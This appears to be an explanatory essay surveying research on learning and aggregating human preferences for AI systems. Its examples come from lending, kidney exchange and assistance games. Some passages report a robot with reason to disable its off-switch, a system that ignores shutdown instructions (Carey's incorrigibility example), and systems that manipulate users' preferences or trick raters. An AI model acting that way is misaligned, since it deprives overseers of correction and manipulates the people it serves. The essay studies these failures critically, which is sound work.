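Standard training can do much worse when the model has to stay close to the original. Suppose most of the data compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the original model almost never gives. The scores of a and b then mainly reflect how often people prefer each to c. A tiny minority who love b can give it the higher score, even if everyone else gets some value from a and none from b. Since the system can hardly ever give c, it has to choose between a and b, and it picks b. If the pairs in the data are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

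These results describe worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. The exponential result also relies on comparison data that differ greatly from the original model's answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. Even the guarantee for Nash learning covers only the average across everyone, so a particular group could still do badly.

### Models that vote

Another approach is to openly choose a rule for combining people's preferences. In virtual democracy, researchers train a model of each person's preferences and use its predictions as that person's votes on new cases. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) did this for accidents involving self-driving cars, and *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues) did it for food donations. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman,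 Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) pooled people's answers into one set of weights instead of modeling each person separately.

| | Self-driving cars | Food donations | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website | 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a food charity | 100 online workers, then another 289 |
| What the system learned | How each person weighs features such as the number and age of the victims | How each person weighs factors such as travel time and poverty | A score for each of eight types of patient |
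| Did participants accept the result? | The evaluation did not ask them | They trusted it and saw it as fair | The evaluation did not ask them |

Visitors to the Moral Machine website decided whom a car with failed brakes should hit. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that the site was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues used its 18 million comparisons to fit a model for each visitor, then averaged the models' weights into a single model that could decide quickly. The averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

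That test shows that the summary matches the individual models, but it doesn't show whether those models match the people. Visitors made only about 14 comparisons each, and in a simpler simulation with 30 per person, the models found the right winner 84 per cent of the time. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. They also prove that the same option would be a winner under all the common voting rules when they are applied to the summary model. But this is because averaging has already reduced the preferences of 1.3 million people to a single set of preferences with some random variation.

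412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, wanted to spread donations more evenly, because 20 per cent of recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and most also wrote their own scoring rules. On 50 new comparisons, models trained on participants' earlier choices matched their answers 83 per cent of the time on average, while the handwritten rules matched them 78 per cent of the time. Ten of the 15 people who chose between the two picked the trained model. One man kept his own rule even though it predicted his answers less accurately, because he thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case decisions.

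For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. All but one participant thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 per cent of the votes. In a test on past donations, this method distributed them more equally than human dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency.

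The participants' approval is encouraging, but they had volunteered for the project and helped build the system, and eight of the 23 left before the final sessions. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients had no experience of how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them.

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. Freedman and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness was chosen in 94 per cent of comparisons, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 6 per cent. The researchers used the resulting scores only to break ties between plans that gave the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations, about 62 per cent of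 patients still found a match, but patients of the highest-scoring type now did so nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type.

The scores don't show how much more one transplant is worth than another. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, that doesn't make the young patient's transplant nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about their scores, and found that evenly spaced scores in the same order gave almost the same matches. They advise against using their weights in a real exchange, where setting the weights would need input from patients, donors and doctors.

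### When the majority is prejudiced

Suppose most of a lender's customers would mildly prefer that it reject applicants from a migrant district. Few would say so in a survey, but their comparisons could reveal the preference, and a method built to find unstated preferences might well detect it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) names this danger in its title.

Noothigattu and colleagues quote a defence of combining many people's views from Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, who say that individual moral mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". That works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most people share. Counting how strongly each person is affected offers only limited protection against such a prejudice. If 40 applicants would each lose 5 units, their total loss of 200 outweighs the gains of 199 customers who each gain 1, but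 not those of 201.

A developer can restrict which preferences count. Freedman and colleagues first asked people which attributes a kidney policy should consider, and left out race, which most respondents did not find an acceptable factor. Lee and colleagues withheld the addresses and types of recipient organisations because participants might have used them to guess the race, gender or age of the organisations' clients. Leaving out race does not rule out bias, as the hospital algorithm showed. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice. That is true, so a developer who leaves it out can't claim merely to report what people want. Noothigattu and colleagues included gender and profession, but they question whether either should help decide who lives.

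Another filter comes from the economist Amartya Sen's work on "nosy" preferences, which are about other people's choices rather than one's own life. Stanford's slides suggest respecting people's preferences about their own outcomes by default, and overriding preferences that would seriously harm others. This would exclude the customers' wish to keep migrants out. But a filter that removed every preference about other people would also discard all the answers in the kidney study, because participants were deciding which other people should get a transplant.

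Who votes also matters. A lender could give more votes to the applicants whom a decision affects most, or ask only them. The food charity's participants gave staff the most influence because staff knew the whole operation, not because they had the most at stake.

Rights can also set limits that no vote can override. Noothigattu and colleagues would let their system vote only when the law does not settle what the car should do, and Freedman and colleagues never give up a transplant to favour a preferred patient. Regulation B forbids a lender to treat applicants worse because of their national origin, however many customers would like it to. But such limits protect people only from harms that someone thought to prohibit, and a prejudiced majority may also influence the law.

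A third response is to have people deliberate before they answer. The 289 participants in the kidney study took an average of seven minutes to read a short introduction and make 28 comparisons. The food charity's participants had several sessions over a year, in which they wrote down their rules, tested them on new cases and saw how other groups' priorities differed from their own. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided that size should not matter. This deliberation may also reduce the number of answers that don't reflect any preference.

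But people can also apply a prejudice consistently, and a discussion is less likely to expose it if the people it harms are absent. All but one of the food charity's participants were white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers. They planned to recruit more minority participants in their next study and to look for a way to include the charity's clients.

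## Acting on preferences that remain uncertain

A lender can collect thousands of judgements, choose a rule for combining them, and still not know what a particular applicant wants. Many learning methods pick the reward function that best fits the evidence and maximise it as if it were certain. A system can instead consider several plausible reward functions and take its remaining uncertainty into account when it decides. It might avoid actions that could be disastrous, ask the person, or fall back on norms that most people share.

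### The written objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the objective. A designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour in them. The reward function is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence of what the designer wants in any others.

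In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice forgot to account for. If it follows her reward function literally, it drives through the lava, because the function has no penalty for it.

Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as a choice she made, and applies the noisy-choice formula to it. The probability that she would write a particular reward function is proportional to

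exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in the situations she foresaw)

The robot then works backwards to the true reward functions that would explain what she wrote. It can rule out that she strongly prefers robots to be on her grass, because the function she wrote would then have produced bad behaviour on her own test map. But that map had no lava, so a true reward function that heavily penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it, and the robot should stay unsure about lava.

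Uncertainty about the value of lava isn't enough to protect the robot. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, the dirt route takes 10 steps, and a shortcut across one square of lava takes 6. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for the lava square.

| Route | Lava is worth −50 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −56 | −6 | 44 | −6 | −56 |
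| Dirt | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut, just as it would without any uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the dirt route.

In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward function literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked less well when the robot first sorted every square into the categories Alice knew about, because it could mistake lava for the target.

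A lending system could reason in the same way about new data. If the lender wrote the system's reward function when applications listed only income and debts, the lack of a penalty for using data on when people shop doesn't mean that applicants, or even the lender, would approve of using it. A cautious system would not use the data until someone had considered whether it should.

But a cautious robot would also avoid the unfamiliar square if it held a pot of gold. The method works only if the robot's list of possible reward functions includes something close to the true one. It also assumes that designers make random mistakes, so it would not correct for a designer who consistently overlooks the interests of refused applicants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot's uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

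### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an assistant is helping a borrower with a loan application and could phone his employer to confirm his salary. There is a 60 per cent chance that he would welcome the call, which would then be worth 10 to him, and a 40 per cent chance that he is hiding the debt from his employer, in which case the call would be worth −20. Asking him first would take some of his time, which is worth 1 to him.

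| | He would welcome the call (60%) | He is hiding the debt (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the employer | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then phone only if he agrees | 9 | −1 | 5 |

Asking is the best option because the answer can change what the assistant does. If the chance that he would welcome the call were above 95 per cent, the risk of upsetting him would be too small to justify the question, and the assistant should phone. If the chance were below 10 per cent, the assistant should drop the idea without asking.

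*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version of this result. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. If the person always makes the right decision and deferring has no drawback of its own, the robot never expects to do worse by deferring. It expects to do better if it thinks the action might be either good or bad for the person. A robot that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by leaving the switch alone, and if it expects the person to make mistakes, it has a reason to disable the switch.

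People make mistakes, which lowers the value of asking them. If the borrower misunderstands the question and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the expected value of asking falls from 5 to 3.6. If he answers correctly less than about 64 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

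### Assistance games

An assistance game extends this reasoning to a long series of actions. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but at the start only the person knows what it is. While trying to help, the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Its reward depends on the person's actual goal, so it gains nothing by tricking the person into giving it a high rating, whereas a system trained on ratings might.

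These games are very hard to solve, and for years researchers solved only small ones, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger one, set in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. A neural network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

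With a simulated partner, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3 per cent. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed other incorrect blocks.

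The players had an exact blueprint, so the study does not show that an assistant could infer a goal the person couldn't describe. Its results depended heavily on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried models that choose nearly optimal actions, including one that approximates the noisy-choice formula. These models predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than people do. A model that combined planning with recordings of five real players worked much better.

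Researchers have since adapted the approach to language models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that people express in ordinary language and that change over time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a calculation like the one in the phone-call example. Its assistant lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. This is better than asking whatever would reduce uncertainty the most. The assistant may learn a lot by asking what a loan is for, but the question wastes the applicant's time if the assistant would fill in the same form whatever the answer.

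On a benchmark of cooking tasks, this assistant satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of users' hidden preferences. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. But the new assistant had seen examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. In a separate test where users could correct a poor answer, it asked less and relied more on their corrections. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they tended to ask for less clarification when they had more time to think.

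Both tests used software that simulated users and always replied. Real borrowers may ignore a question or resent it, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real people an important next step.

### When the model of the person is wrong

The case for asking depends on the system estimating its own uncertainty reasonably well. Suppose the assistant estimates a 97 per cent chance that the borrower would welcome a call to his employer, when the true chance is 60 per cent. It calculates an expected value of 9.1 for phoning and 8.7 for asking, so it phones. The true expected values are −2 for phoning and 5 for asking. The assistant correctly applied the rule for deciding when to ask, but to a bad estimate.

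Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a similar error can make a system ignore an instruction to shut down. In one example, there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer made a sign error in the system's reward function. The faulty system calculates that a certain action is good whatever the person wants. An instruction to stop gives it information about the person's wishes, but none that would change its decision. The possible damage is so large that the person cannot expect a positive result from the system, whatever instructions they give.

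If the programmers instead make the system obey every shutdown instruction automatically, the person can again expect a positive result. This still fails if the system can avoid situations where the switch works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified component, rather than on an entire model of human preferences being right.

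Designers can also reduce the risk by including more factors in the model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra factors make it obey more. But a designer can't deliberately include a factor that nobody has thought of.

How a system interprets corrections matters too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. The robot is 75 per cent sure that the person wants shape A, but the person wants shape B. The next block can go on top or at the side. Both positions suit A equally well, but only the side suits B. The person puts the block at the side. If the robot treats this only as a step in the task, the move is twice as likely under B as under A, so the probability of B rises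 from 25 to 40 per cent. The robot still finishes shape A, and the person had no move that would have prevented it.

If the robot instead assumes that the person is trying to communicate, it can reason that someone who wanted A would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, and conclude that the person wants B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for a class of games in which one action can reveal the goal. Earlier researchers had worried that such robots depend too much on people intending to send signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot becomes more responsive to people and easier to correct whether or not the assumption is accurate. That is an advantage, but someone who wanted A and put the block at the side without thinking about the robot could now get the wrong shape.

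### Deciding whether a preference applies

A system can be right about what someone likes and still be wrong to act on it. Suppose a borrower tells a chatbot that she enjoys jokes and emojis, then asks it to write to her lender about a missed payment. She probably doesn't want either in the letter. Applying a preference where the context rules it out is called over-personalisation.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) gave language models lists of stored preferences, only some of which suited the request. The models usually did well when they only had to label each preference "apply" or "suppress". On one benchmark, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model correctly labelled 99 per cent of the unsuitable preferences "suppress". But when it had to write a response, it used those same preferences heavily, with an average leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

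The researchers could still detect from the models' internal activity which preferences applied, so the models still had that information. The problem arose when the models used it to decide. When a small model from the French company Mistral had to label the preferences and then write a response, the share of unsuitable preferences it labelled correctly fell from 84 to 19 per cent, even though it had not yet written any of the response.

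Jang and his co-authors explain this as a bias towards applying preferences. Suppose a model calculates a score for each preference and applies those that score above 0. A suitable preference scores 3 and an unsuitable one scores −1. If the instruction to write a response adds 2 to both scores, they become 5 and 1. The model still ranks the two correctly but now applies both. Subtracting 2 would correct this. The researchers found that subtracting a fixed amount from real models' scores reduced leakage and largely preserved the use of suitable preferences. Giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference.

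The study covered fairly small models, so larger ones may behave differently. The right amount to subtract also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Leaving out a joke does little harm, but mentioning a borrower's illness in a letter to her employer could get her fired.

Systems can also read preferences too narrowly. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who does not want to share their location in real time but asks how to keep their family updated. A service that automatically shares the location on arrival would meet the literal request. But it would also build a record of the user's movements, which someone who cares about privacy might like even less.

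Li and colleagues trained a model to criticise its own reasoning for mistakes like this. People who rated its conversations gave it an average of 3.92 out of 5 for how well it matched users' preferences, slightly above the 3.86 for the best alternative. The training examples came from AI models playing various experts, so they reflect those models' predictions of what a user might want. The user in the example may object only to live tracking, and the system could find out by asking a quick question.

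### What a contract leaves out

Sometimes a system has nobody to ask about a preference, or too little time to ask. People face the same problem when they work under agreements that don't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the worker's duties and pay in every possible situation, but nobody can write one because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't enforce terms they can't check. Designers of reward functions face similar obstacles, which is why the paper calls errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

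Incomplete contracts still work most of the time. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. Law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and if she broke the vase she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same written reward would knock it over. The robot that learned from the state of Alice's room could avoid this only if the room held evidence that Alice cared about the vase, whereas the worker needs no evidence about her particular employer.

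Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can work out what a community's norms require in a particular case, because they consider programming a list of norms into a robot as impossible as writing a complete contract. A worker carrying boxes would normally avoid knocking over a vase, for example, but should disregard it if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need. Language models have since made this approach more realistic because they learn much about norms from text. But a model that can describe a norm will not necessarily follow it, and it has no wages or reputation to lose if it doesn't.

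Economists also have advice on what to leave out of a reward function. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that isn't. For instance, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same logic, a lender that can't measure considerate treatment may do better with weaker rewards for processing applications quickly.

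### Standards in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that norms should replace preferences as the main target of alignment, not just fill the gaps. It questions whether preferences capture what people value, and whether being rational means satisfying as many of them as possible. It also points out that the standard theory of rational choice does not determine which preferences are morally acceptable. It proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on.

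A good loan officer already works somewhat like this. She explains the costs honestly, keeps files confidential and treats similar applicants alike, rather than trying to maximise the satisfaction of her employer, the applicant or the public. These standards would stop her from refusing applicants because they live in a migrant district, even if most of the bank's customers wanted her to.

A system can rarely negotiate with everyone before each decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that it should approximate the agreement people would reach, using quicker methods when time or computing power is short.

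A defender of preferences can reply that people have preferences about standards too. An applicant may want the bank to follow its rules even when they count against him. An assistance game can include such wishes because, as Laidlaw and his co-authors note, the hidden part of the reward function can represent any information about the shared goal. Negotiating a standard also requires finding out what people want and deciding what to do when they disagree, so it faces the same problems of elicitation and voting. No general standard can determine whether a particular borrower would mind a call to his employer.

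For these reasons, a system still needs to learn preferences, but the objection that some preferences should not count remains unanswered. A lender could use agreed standards to limit what its system may do, and learned preferences to choose among the remaining options.

Some AI companies now publish the standards they want their models to follow. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in May 2024 and released another version in December 2025. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and a new one, about 23,000 words long, in January 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to provide this kind of specification.

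Publishing these documents lets outsiders compare how a model behaves with how its developer wants it to behave. Anthropic has experimented with public input, but the companies still decide what the documents contain, which falls well short of an agreement among everyone affected. Even a long document will leave gaps, and people can recognise more than they can write down as criteria. A model therefore has to interpret its constitution much as the worker interprets her contract.

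### When a system changes what people want

The methods described so far mostly treat a person's preferences as fixed, although the system may not know them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when the system can change those preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health because that is easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. She would end up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

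A simple calculation shows the same problem. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and being shown one is worth −100 to him. After seeing one he becomes a believer, and each further one is worth 100. Showing him three is therefore worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in total, compared with 0 for showing him none. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards as he experiences them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

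Carroll and his co-authors compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. The table shows how five of them work in this example.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system plans only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm, so it may favour clickbait |
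| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he had started as one | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Every version of Bob must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Can prevent the system from helping at all |

Relying on a person's initial preferences can backfire in another way. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition would push him into a life he then dislikes and keep him in it.

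Carroll and colleagues find that all eight options either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Tutors and therapists are supposed to change people, so a system can't solve the problem by never influencing anyone. The same numbers could describe a student who hates the first music lesson and loves the rest. Whether an influence is legitimate therefore depends on facts and values that the numbers don't include.

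A lender could change applicants' preferences without trying to. After years of unexplained refusals, applicants may stop expecting reasons. If the lender then surveyed them, it might find little demand for explanations and conclude that it didn't need to spend money on writing them. Comparing its applicants with those of a lender that gives reasons could reveal the effect, but the lender would still have to decide which group's preferences to follow.
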